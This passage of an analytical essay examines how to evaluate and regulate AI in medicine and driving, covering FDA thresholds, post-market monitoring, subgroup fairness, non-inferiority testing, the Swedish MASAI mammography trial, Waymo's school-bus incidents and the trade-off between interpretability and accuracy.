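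Utah's prescription pilot is designed around that kind of move. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of Doctronic's recommendations to renew, but that doesn't settle whether the company should automate the process. Someone has to decide what rate of agreement would be high enough, and find out who was right when the physicians and Doctronic disagreed.

### Who sets the thresholds?

The FDA's approach would leave many of these decisions to manufacturers at first. They would choose a form of clinical confirmation, justify it, and fix the pass marks before testing. The FDA suggests that whoever judges the answers, whether a person or a language model, should be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. WSGR adds that outside organisations might keep secret sets of test cases. This would address a common problem with public tests, where a model may have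 seen the answers during training.

Independent judges can tell whether software met a pass mark, but not whether the pass mark was right. For the chest-pain software, someone has to decide how many needless trips to hospital are acceptable to avoid one missed heart attack. Medical knowledge helps to estimate the harm from each, but how to weigh one against the other is a value judgement. The Chamber wants industry and standards bodies to help write the evaluation standards. They know the technology well, but manufacturers also gain from low pass marks, so patients and their clinicians need at least as much say.

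Peter Elkin, who chairs biomedical informatics at the University at Buffalo, told an FDA advisory meeting in 2024 that local governance probably matters more than national governance, because "value sets are often local". RAPS reports that others at the meeting were unsure whether responsibility lay with the FDA, manufacturers or health systems. Elkin's point applies to the chest-pain case, because a needless trip to hospital is a much greater burden for someone who lives three hours away than for someone who lives nearby.

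A hospital that sets its own threshold must be able to check whether the software meets it. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, doubted in 2024 that any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in use, according to MedTech Dive. A workable arrangement would be for the regulator to set a minimum threshold and supply the tests, while hospitals choose stricter thresholds where their patients need them.

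### Do separate skills add up to judgement?

The comparison with doctors assumes that a sample of tests is as informative about software as it is about a person. Examiners know from long experience which human abilities go together. A doctor who can explain the treatment of a rare heart defect will almost certainly notice if the file in front of her belongs to a patient of a different age and sex. Software may answer the hard question correctly and still miss an obvious problem like this. An early version of ChatGPT got a passing score on the American medical licensing exam in 2023, and Digital Health Insights observes that three years later human clinicians were in no danger of losing their jobs.

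Separate scores for each skill can also hide how often a whole consultation goes well. Suppose a consultation requires five skills, such as gathering information, recognising emergencies and calculating a dose, and the software performs each correctly 95% of the time. If its failures are unrelated, it gets everything right in about 77% of consultations. If they all occur in the same consultations, the figure is 95%. The five scores are the same in both cases, so evaluators have to observe complete consultations to learn how often the software gets everything right.

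The Chamber objects to general "competency" for a similar reason. It wants developers to show where the software is reliable at particular tasks, where it isn't, and what remains uncertain, without implying that the software has human-like competence. Defining the task narrowly does reduce the judgement that software needs. For example, a program that only renews prescriptions doesn't have to choose a first treatment.

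The software still has to notice when a case falls outside its task. When Daniel Aaron's patient mentions a headache during a renewal, someone needs to work out whether the drug is responsible. The FDA's safety tests check whether software hands over such cases without handing over everything. But a test can include only the unusual cases its designers thought of, and the pneumonia researchers hadn't thought of asthma. Running the software silently on thousands of real patients would reveal some of the cases the designers missed.

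A more serious problem arises when a hospital introduces many approved programs. One renews a patient's prescriptions, another reads her scans, and a third adjusts her insulin. Each has passed its own test, but none is designed to check whether her tiredness, weight loss and rising insulin dose have a single cause. A family doctor who saw her for all three might have suspected one. Nobody tested whether the programs together could replace the doctor, even though they now do most of the doctor's work. A graded system therefore also needs to require evaluators to compare the whole service before and after such a change.

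### Does monitoring catch harm in time?

The FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring once it is in use. Manufacturers could repeat the benchmark tests on a schedule and after every major change. Independent clinicians could review samples of real cases. Statistical checks could detect a gradual decline in performance, for instance one caused by changes in the patient population. The FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

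Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before approval tests one version of the software in one group of patients, months before launch. The supplier of the underlying language model may later change the model without asking the device manufacturer. Monitoring continues after such changes, and Innolitics thinks it can catch failures that no earlier study would have predicted. Innolitics sells this kind of help to manufacturers, and it openly welcomes the prospect that they could earn revenue before paying for most of the evidence. Its point about changing software is still a good one, because a study of last year's version is weak evidence about this year's.

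Monitoring takes longer to detect errors that are rare or hard to see. Suppose a program handles 10,000 patients a month and seriously harms one in every 1,000. If clinicians review a random 1% of cases, or 100 a month, they would take about ten months on average to find one harmful error, and by then the program would have harmed about 100 people. Reviewers could find errors faster by concentrating on patients who returned within a few days. Repeating the benchmarks could expose a faulty update before it reached any patient, provided the fault affected the test questions.

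Some harm stays hidden for much longer. If software misses a small tumour on a scan, the patient goes home reassured, and the error may go unnoticed until she has symptoms a year or two later. A clinician who reviews a sample of cleared scans might catch the error sooner, but only if the sample includes hers.

Someone also has to do the monitoring. When the FDA asked earlier how to track AI devices in use, patients called for stronger reporting, medical groups said it was the manufacturers' job, and device companies opposed new requirements, according to MedTech Dive. The trade association CTA acknowledges that few established protocols exist for who should monitor generative AI in healthcare, or how. Patients can't easily do it themselves, because they can't report software's mistakes if they don't know it was involved. Cordovano, a patient, told the FDA's advisers in 2024 that patients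 have no idea where AI is being used in their care.

The Paragon Health Institute proposes concentrating surveillance on devices that are both unpredictable and capable of serious harm. That is a reasonable way to use limited staff, but these are also the devices for which late detection is worst. Monitoring is a better substitute for early evidence when errors are mild, quick to appear and correctable. The strep program fits this description fairly well, since a patient whose throat doesn't improve will usually come back within days. For the stroke program, monitoring would reveal each error only after an injury or a death, so most of the evidence is needed before the program is used.

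## Whether a better average can hide worse decisions

Trials and monitoring usually report an average over all patients, and that average can improve while decisions get worse for some patients. Suppose a hospital sees 10,000 patients, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. Its doctors correctly diagnose 88% of each group. An AI system correctly diagnoses 94% of group A but only 80% of group B.

| | Doctors | AI system |
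|---|---|---|
| Errors in group A (8,000 patients) | 960 | 480 |
| Errors in group B (2,000 patients) | 240 | 400 |
| Total errors | 1,200 | 880 |
| Average accuracy | 88% | 91.2% |

The AI system makes 320 fewer errors in total than the doctors. A hospital that looked only at the totals wouldn't notice that the system gets one in five diagnoses wrong in group B, where the doctors got about one in eight wrong.

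### What each position concludes

The AI system fails the every-respect rule if the list of dimensions includes accuracy for each group, but passes if it includes only overall accuracy. Anyone who wants the rule to protect group B therefore has to include each group's accuracy in the list before the test.

On the simplest outcome-first view, the hospital should switch, because 880 errors are better than 1,200. But someone who judges by results can treat some errors as worse than others. Switching prevents 480 errors in group A and causes 160 more in group B, so keeping the doctors is better if an error in group B is more than three times as bad as one in group A. That could be true if group B's patients tend to have a faster-growing cancer.

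A third option is to use the AI system for group A and keep the doctors for group B. That gives 720 errors, fewer than either process alone. London's advice to find out where a system stops being accurate leads to this arrangement. As with Hinton's two surgeons, it works only if the hospital can tell beforehand who belongs to which group. Age is in the record and breast density is visible on the scan, but if group B consists of people with a rare form of the disease, the hospital can't identify them until they have been diagnosed.

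Whatever the system's accuracy, defenders of the explanation-owed view would want a patient in group B to be able to find out why it reached its conclusion about her and how often it is wrong for people like her. If she could, this view alone would give them no reason to object to the 160 extra errors. If no patient could get an explanation, they would object on behalf of group A too.

Supporters of graded requirements would first ask how much harm an error could cause. If the system recommends creams for rashes, they might accept it for everyone and warn group B. If it diagnoses strokes, they would want separate evidence for group B and would probably approve it for group A only.

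Dividing the patients therefore appeals to people who otherwise disagree. Whether the every-respect rule allows it depends on how evaluators measure fairness. Dividing them makes the hospital right for 94% of group A and 88% of group B, which creates a six-point gap where there was none. If the size of the gap is a dimension, the rule forbids the change, even though it halves the errors in group A and leaves group B's accuracy unchanged. Forbidding it invites what philosophers call the *levelling-down objection* to equality, that it seems odd to prefer a situation in which some people do worse and nobody does better. Evaluators can avoid the problem by measuring the worse-off group's accuracy instead of the gap, since that accuracy is 88% before and after.

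### Pareto dominance

Economists have a precise term for being better without any trade-off. Let *f*₁ to *f*ₖ be measures on which a lower number is better, such as error rates. Process X *Pareto-dominates* process Y if both of these hold:

- *f*ᵢ(X) ≤ *f*ᵢ(Y) for every measure *i*
- *f*ᵢ(X) < *f*ᵢ(Y) for at least one measure *i*

The first condition is the every-respect rule. In the hospital, the error rates for groups A and B are (12%, 12%) for the doctors, (6%, 20%) for the AI system and (6%, 12%) for the divided arrangement. Neither the doctors nor the AI system dominates the other, but the divided arrangement dominates both. If evaluators add the gap between the groups as a third measure, the figures become (12, 12, 0), (6, 20, 14) and (6, 12, 6). The divided arrangement still dominates the AI system but no longer dominates the doctors.

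### Beating many people on every measure at once

Human decision-makers also differ from each other, so comparing a system with their average can be misleading. Suppose one loan officer misjudges 10% of applications, with a six-point gap in error rates between men and women, and another misjudges 14%, with a one-point gap. Their averages are 12% and 3.5 points. A system with an 11% error rate and a three-point gap beats both averages, but it doesn't beat either officer on both measures, because the first makes fewer errors and the second has a smaller gap.

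*Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) proposes a test that avoids this problem. It compares the system with many sets of human decisions and calculates the share of sets that the system equals or beats on every measure. A system is *γ-superhuman* if that share is at least γ (gamma). A system that equalled or beat 45 of 50 loan officers on every measure would be 90%-superhuman, while the system in the example above scores zero. The test compares whole sets because error rates and gaps between groups can only be calculated from many decisions, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that 90% of applicants get a better decision.

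This share is hard to use for training a system, because a small improvement often leaves the count unchanged and so gives the training program no direction. The researchers use a smoother quantity called *subdominance*. For one measure and one set of human decisions, it is

max(0, α × (system's score − human score) + 1)

where lower scores are better and 1/α is the margin by which the system should win. Take a margin of five percentage points on the error rate, so that α is 20, and a system with 20% errors. Against a person with 26% errors, the subdominance is 0, because the system wins by more than the margin. Against a person with 23% it is 0.4, since the system wins by too little, and against a person with 18% it is 1.4. The training program adds up the results over all measures, averages them over all the human sets, and adjusts the system to make the total smaller. It also learns a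 suitable α for each measure. Any set that the system fails to beat on some measure contributes more than 1, so the average is never lower than the share of sets the system fails to beat. Pushing the average down therefore pushes that share down too.

Memarrast and colleagues tested the method on two standard datasets. In one, the system uses American census records to predict who earns more than $50,000. In the other, called COMPAS, it uses records of criminal defendants to predict who will reoffend. They measured the error rate and three kinds of gap between groups. On data it hadn't seen, the system beat between 96% and 100% of the reference sets on all four measures. An earlier method designed to satisfy all three fairness measures as far as possible beat between 0% and 42%.

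But none of the reference decisions came from people. The researchers produced 50 sets of decisions for each dataset by running existing fairness algorithms on random parts of the data, in some experiments after flipping a fifth of the outcomes and group labels at random. Real loan officers and judges don't make random mistakes like these, and they may share a bias or know something that isn't in the file. Two older methods also beat every reference set in one of the four experiments, so those sets were not very hard to beat. The experiments show that software can be trained to beat a varied group of algorithm-made decisions on several measures at once, but not that it would beat human professionals.

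Memarrast and colleagues also acknowledge that their system accounts only for the kinds of fairness their measures cover, and that their method assumes the human decisions are well-intentioned attempts at a reasonable balance. If the decisions aren't, a system could beat all of them on every fairness measure and still be unfair.

### Limits on improving fairness and performance together

If the AI system in the hospital does badly in group B, its developers may be able to improve it there without losing accuracy in group A. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove that such improvements have a limit for yes-or-no decisions based on a prediction. They consider every possible rule that uses a given set of facts about each person, whatever software carries it out. A rule is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other rule is at least as good in both fairness and results for the decision-maker,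 and better in one of them. On the frontier, any gain in fairness makes the results worse for the decision-maker.

They also show that under these rules the decision-maker estimates each person's probability of the relevant outcome, such as repaying a loan, and applies a cut-off that may differ between groups. Usually people above the cut-off get the loan or the treatment. But for some ways of measuring fairness, the best rule for one group selects people *below* a cut-off. Wilms and Heitz give an example with an invented population and a payoff that could describe a drug that helps people who have a disease and harms those who don't. To bring the groups' average benefit close together at the least cost to the decision-maker, the rule selects people in one group who are less likely to be ill and passes over those who are more likely to be. The gap closes at least partly because that group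 benefits less from treatment. This is levelling down again, and it shows that a rule can be on the frontier even though no doctor should follow it.

The proof doesn't make the every-respect rule impossible to satisfy, because the rule requires AI to match people, who can't get past the frontier either if they use the same facts. If people's decisions fall short of the frontier, some possible decision rule does better on at least one of the two measures and no worse on the other. But doctors may know things the software doesn't, such as that a patient struggled to get out of her chair, and then the software may have no decision rule that matches them. Giving the software more information moves the frontier. The proof also covers only performance and one fairness score at a time, so evaluators can't use it to work out what is achievable on a list of ten dimensions.

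Many systems in use are probably far from the frontier. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, developed a statistical test of whether an algorithm can be improved. An analyst uses part of the data to search for a better algorithm, then uses the rest to check whether it improves accuracy for each group and fairness between them. She repeats this with different random divisions of the data and reports the median result, which makes it harder to pick a lucky division. The researchers applied the test to the algorithm that used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need, and found that large gains in fairness were possible without any loss of accuracy. So when a company claims that group B must get worse results for group A to get better ones, a regulator can ask it to show that no available alternative avoids the loss. American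 discrimination law already has a similar step, in which a court or agency considers whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) imagine a court choosing between three tools for predicting whether defendants are dangerous. The first is fairly accurate but overestimates the risk more often for Black and male defendants. The second has no such bias but makes slightly more errors about everyone. The third is as accurate as the first and as unbiased as the second, but it needs more sensitive personal data. Each tool is worse than each of the others in some respect, so the court has to decide which drawbacks to accept.

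Bambauer and Zarsky then ask whether the answer changes if judges without a tool tend to be less accurate, more biased and more intrusive. If all three tools did better than the judges in each of these ways, the every-respect rule would allow any of them to replace or guide the judges, but the court would still have to decide which was best. Bambauer and Zarsky propose that where the law sets no priority between kinds of fairness, a tool should count as "fair enough" if its developers made the trade-offs deliberately and carefully. That is better than criticising every tool for whichever flaw it has. But developers can deliberately choose the trade-off that suits their customers, so a court that buys the tool should make the choice itself and publish it.

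### Turning the every-respect rule into a test

Evaluators see only a sample of a system's decisions. If they required the AI to score at least as high as the doctors in the sample, an equally good system would fail about half the time by chance. They allow for this with a non-inferiority margin, which they fix before collecting any data.

Suppose the margin for diagnostic accuracy is two percentage points, and the AI is half a point less accurate than the doctors in a trial. The evaluators calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. In a large trial, the interval might run from 1.5 points worse to 0.5 points better. Even the low end is within the margin, so the AI passes. In a small trial, it might run from four points worse to three points better. The AI then fails because it might be more than two points worse, though the trial hasn't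 shown that it is worse at all. Similarly, a report of "no significant difference" isn't evidence that two processes are equally good, since a trial with very few patients will rarely detect a difference.

The every-respect rule allows no trade-offs, so the AI must pass this test on every dimension. This also protects patients from an AI that passes by luck. If the AI's true performance falls short by more than the margin on any dimension, it has at most a 2.5% chance of passing that test, so its chance of passing all of them is no higher. Evaluators therefore don't need to make each test stricter to make up for running many of them.

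If a system must pass on every dimension, good systems will often fail. A test's *power* is the probability that an acceptable system passes it, and researchers often design trials for 90% power. With ten independent dimensions and 90% power on each, an acceptable system has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing all ten. Raising that chance to 90% requires about 99% power on each dimension, which takes roughly three-quarters more patients than 90% power does.

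These figures assume that luck on one dimension is independent of luck on another. If several results depend on the same patients, good and bad luck will tend to occur together, and the chance of passing every test is higher than 35%. A system that is clearly better than doctors on a dimension will pass that test almost every time. Among systems at least as good as doctors, the requirement is therefore hardest to meet for those that are only about equal, and patients lose least by waiting for these.

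Protecting groups makes the test much more demanding. If evaluators check ten dimensions in each of five groups, there are 50 tests, and with 90% power on each, an acceptable system passes all of them about once in 200 attempts. Small groups also need large trials. If doctors are right 88% of the time and each patient is assessed by only one of the two processes, ruling out a two-point loss in group B takes about 5,500 group B patients on each side. Since group B makes up a fifth of the population, an ordinary trial would have to recruit almost 28,000 people per side. Recruiting extra patients from small groups or combining data from several hospitals would be better than allowing those groups a wider margin, which would give the weakest protection to the people most likely to lose. A shorter list of dimensions would also help, which is one attraction of testing only the competence that a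 particular task needs.

Evaluators also have to compare every version of a system with the same baseline. Suppose each new version may be up to two points less accurate than the one before it. After five updates, the system could be ten points less accurate than the doctors the first version replaced, even though every version passed.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) is one of the best tests so far of AI taking over part of a diagnostic process. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those that scored 9 or less, and two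 read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images, but radiologists were told to read each image themselves before looking at the marks.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found, the false alarms and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main result, the rate of *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one.

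| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using the software found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The researchers had decided that the new process would pass if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in the rate of interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the process narrowly passed. Because the interval includes 1, the trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, and it didn't measure deaths. Some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm, although the researchers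 found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early, non-invasive cancer.

At least one radiologist still looked at every image, and radiologists made every decision to call a woman back for tests. They often disagreed with the software. It marked 655 mammograms as extra-high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. If the hospital had recalled all 655 automatically, about 400 more women would have come in for tests, on top of the 1,110 it did recall. The trial is strong evidence for dropping the second radiologist in most cases, but it can't show what would happen if no radiologist looked at the images.

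The trial also only partly answers whether some groups do worse. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density. But Hernström and colleagues report that screening with AI found fewer invasive lobular cancers, in 31 women compared with 40. This may be chance, since the confidence interval runs from about half as many to a quarter more. With so few cases, though, the trial can't rule out that women with this type of cancer do considerably worse. Its signs on a mammogram are sometimes subtle, so these women are the kind of patients for whom a better average could hide worse decisions.

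The researchers couldn't compare ethnic groups because Swedish clinics don't routinely record ethnicity, although up to 35% of the population invited to screening has an immigrant background. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, a developer's account of its own system in the British health service, reports no notable systematic differences by ethnicity, age, breast density or social background. That is encouraging, but the analysis was exploratory, and finding no notable difference is weaker evidence than ruling out a difference larger than a margin fixed in advance.

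MASAI also didn't test what defenders of explanation care about. The women didn't know which kind of screening they had received. That was good design for counting cancers, but it meant that nobody could ask them how they felt about having one fewer human reader.

### Driverless cars and school buses

Driverless taxis have replaced the human driver, so they test the problem of averages more directly. Waymo, which runs the largest published comparison, reports that its cars drove about 271 million miles without a human driver in five American areas up to June 2026. It calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated. The first figure corresponds to 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three where about 58 were expected. Waymo (2026)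 includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The company did the analysis itself, but even if its benchmark for human drivers were double the true rate, its cars would still have had about 90% fewer serious crashes.

The same cars have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. American states forbid this while the bus's red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 cases in Austin and nine in Atlanta by January 2026. Both school districts asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo updated its software by 17 November 2025 and announced a recall in December, but violations continued.

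In November 2026, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). According to the agency's filing, most of the incidents it had identified took place after the update (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and NHTSA hasn't reached a conclusion.

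None of the Austin incidents involved a collision, so they don't appear in the crash statistics, but that doesn't make them harmless. If a car illegally passes a stopped bus 24 times without hitting anyone, the chance of hitting a child on each pass could still be as high as about 12%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The real figure is surely much lower, but 24 passes are too few to show that.

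Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes him saying that people in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. He may be right that the cars are safer, but Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so comparing them requires knowing how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus.

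It can be hard to separate the machine's performance from that of people. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that National Transportation Safety Board investigators found that six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus during that stop. Because the Waymo drove on after a person gave the wrong answer, a fair comparison has to include the remote staff as part of the new process.

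### Average drivers and careful ones

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry concluded that authorities should license automated driving only if it promises a "positive balance of risks", meaning less harm than human driving causes. By that standard, Waymo's crash figures would count strongly in its favour, and the hospital's AI system would pass too, because 880 errors are fewer than 1,200. But the commission said that a positive balance makes up for remaining risks that are technologically unavoidable, so it doesn't excuse a car for driving past a stopped bus if the car can recognise the bus or wait until someone is sure.

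The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer overall because of them. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, since crash statistics include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In the hospital, the equivalent might be a careful doctor who is right 95% of the time. The AI system would fall short of that standard in both groups, although it makes half as many errors in group A as the hospital's current doctors. A standard based on careful people can thus delay a change that would help most patients, unless regulators treat it as a target and allow the system earlier where the existing service is much worse.

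It can also be hard to say what a careful person would have done. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run into the road near her school, causing minor injuries. Blad reports Waymo's claim that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her, and that by the company's model a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. In that comparison, the human driver is going the same speed in the same place. But a careful driver might already have slowed down, because other children and a crossing guard were nearby and a double-parked car blocked the view. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools when children arrive and leave, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

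## Whether explainability costs accuracy, and how people weigh the two

Much of the disagreement so far assumes that a hospital must choose between an opaque system and a less accurate one with readable reasoning. If an equally accurate explainable system is usually available, hospitals will rarely face that choice. Someone who cares only about results could then accept a demand for explanations, because patients would lose nothing by it.

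### Records in tables

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about *structured data*, meaning tables whose columns hold meaningful facts such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. If someone has prepared such data carefully, she argues, short rules and scoring systems often predict about as well as neural networks. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. The team improved performance significantly by reading its models to find problems in the records and then correcting them.

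Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It uses more than 130 facts about each person. Rudin and her colleagues wrote a program that searches for short lists of rules, and from records in Broward County, Florida, it produced a list that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
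- people with more than three previous offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida data, the list and COMPAS make both kinds of error at similar rates.

The program chooses the list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ (lambda) is the accuracy its designers would give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when the rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point. The designers therefore have to decide in advance how much accuracy a shorter list is worth.

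A short list of facts also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If they enter 130 facts and get each one wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. A comparison on clean data wouldn't count the wrong predictions these mistakes cause.

Comparing interpretable models with COMPAS is a weak test, though, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that people could probably follow its calculation if the company published it. A better test was a 2018 credit-scoring competition whose organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well as the black boxes, and that one she had helped to build won a prize.

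The Florida list also shows that a readable model may do little for the person it assesses. A 19-year-old man with no criminal record can see exactly why the list predicts his arrest. This complete causal explanation lets him see what to object to, but it doesn't justify treating him as a likely offender for being young and male.

Rudin suspects that good interpretable models are common because many quite different models may fit a limited set of records almost equally well. The more varied these models are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple enough to understand. This is a theory, and even if it is right, the simple model may be slightly less accurate than the best one. If it were one percentage point less accurate, it would misdiagnose ten more patients in every 1,000, and London would still ask what patients got in return.

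An article in INSEAD Knowledge describes a comparison of models on nearly 100 standard datasets, from fields such as medical diagnosis, pricing and bankruptcy prediction. On almost 70% of them, the researchers could use a more explainable model without losing accuracy. On the rest, explainability reduced accuracy, so an institution has to find out which group its own data belong to. Grote and Buchholz argue that many supposed trade-offs in machine learning generally turn out to be false on closer examination. If a trade-off is inescapable, they say, all that remains is a value judgement about how to balance the two goods. An ethics committee that starts by debating how much accuracy to give up may not have checked whether it needs to give up any.

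### The pneumonia model twenty years later

The researchers whose model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk gave up accuracy. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, says that neural networks were the most accurate method the researchers tried in the mid-1990s. They decided it wasn't safe to use one on patients and chose logistic regression, which gives each fact about a patient a fixed weight and adds them up. An error could have been serious, because low-risk patients were to be sent home with antibiotics and about one in ten people with pneumonia died.

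In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with a newer kind of model. They accepted that simple models are often significantly less accurate, and tried to avoid the loss with a *generalised additive model*. It calculates a patient's risk score as a sum:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + … + fₖ(asthma)

Each *f* can be a curve of any shape, so the model can learn that risk rises slowly until a certain age and then steeply. A doctor can see from a graph of each curve how much that fact adds to the score. Some versions also include terms for pairs of facts.

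Caruana says in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* that such models are often as accurate as fully complex ones. He helped to develop them, so independent comparisons would be better evidence. If he is right, readable models in the 1990s were less accurate partly because of the methods then available, and researchers later removed much of the difference.

The new model also rated patients with chest pain or heart disease as lower risk, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The researchers now believe the 1990s neural network had learned this too. They hadn't noticed because the readable program that exposed the asthma problem had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease. A hospital therefore can't make an opaque system safe just by checking a readable one trained on the same records, since the two may have learned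 different things.

Developers can edit an additive model, for instance by deleting the term that lowers the score for asthma. The edited model would probably predict slightly less accurately on the old records, in which patients with asthma did well, even though it would be safer for deciding whom to send home. Part of the measured loss of accuracy from using a readable model can therefore come from a flaw in what the test measures.

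### Images and free text

A mammogram consists of millions of pixels rather than columns of data. No pixel means anything alone, so a short rule about pixels would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning is much more accurate than older methods on images and that interpretability is harder to define there. She describes a neural network for recognising birds that compares parts of a new picture with parts of pictures it was trained on. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows. The network adds up these resemblances to reach its answer, so they are part of the calculation itself. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the opaque networks from which researchers built them.

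This makes only part of the process understandable. The network also learns for itself what counts as a resemblance, so a radiologist using a similar system could see that it matched a shadow to an earlier tumour without knowing what the two had in common. Success with birds is also weak evidence about tumours, which may differ from healthy tissue in ways that have no name.

Free text is harder still for Rudin's argument, which relies on having meaningful facts from the start. When a patient writes that she has been "off her food since the new tablets", a person or a program has to turn the sentence into facts before a short rule can use it. If a language model does this, a misreading can lead to a wrong decision even when the rule is clear. A fixed protocol like UpDoc's at least keeps the dosing rules readable, but there is often no good protocol for diagnosis from a patient's own account.

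Rudin's and Caruana's evidence also predates today's chatbots, so it can't show that a readable program would match a chatbot at taking a history and suggesting a diagnosis. Researchers still disagree about how general the trade-off is. In October 2025, Hunsicker, König and Langer wrote in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* that the most accurate methods are often the least transparent. But they did not treat this as fixed, since it can depend on the field and the resources available.

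### Do people understand readable models better?

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested the common assumption that simple models are easier to understand. They studied machine learning in public policy, where a person works with the model's output, and measured how well people performed tasks that required understanding the model. They found that black boxes could be as explainable to these users as interpretable models. They suggest that interpretable models may be harder to follow than researchers assume, and that extra information about a model may confuse people and make them perform worse. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but they didn't find interpretable models superior either.

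This is a reason not to choose a readable model merely because its formula fits on a page. A loan applicant may learn no more from a formula with 20 weighted terms than from a well-written summary of a neural network. But a readable model can still be useful to auditors, because they can check the 20 terms, while the summary may be wrong about the network.

### Who bears the cost of explainability

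Rudin thinks money explains much of the demand for black boxes. A company can charge for every prediction from a secret model, but hardly anyone would pay for three rules that fit on a card. Interpretable models also take more work to build, because finding the best short rule list can be computationally very hard and experts have to define what counts as readable in their field. She argues that for high-stakes decisions this work costs less than using a flawed model.

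Some people in industry share her suspicion. In March 2019, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), held discussions with data scientists, executives and lawyers. According to its *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), participants in the executives' session thought that some organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse for not explaining decisions, and that the real obstacle was more likely to be cost.

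Rudin considers a law that would forbid black-box models in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Someone who puts outcomes first could support this, because it would never require an institution to accept worse results. But if no company expects to profit from the interpretable model, nobody may build it, and the law would never apply. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum to create such models for public use.

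Rudin also considers a weaker law, which would require a company selling a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital could then see whether giving up readable reasoning would gain it ten extra correct diagnoses per 1,000 or none. The company would have a motive to put little effort into the interpretable model, although she expects the risk of criticism to discourage this. Having an independent team build that model would be safer.

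### Two citizens' juries

Even if the trade-off can often be avoided, institutions need to know what to do when it is real. In February 2019, the ICO and a patient-safety research centre in Manchester put this question to two *citizens' juries*, one in Coventry and one in Manchester. On each jury, 18 members of the public spent five days hearing evidence, discussing it and voting. They heard a neutral account of the trade-off, a lawyer on data protection, one speaker who argued for accuracy and another for explanation.

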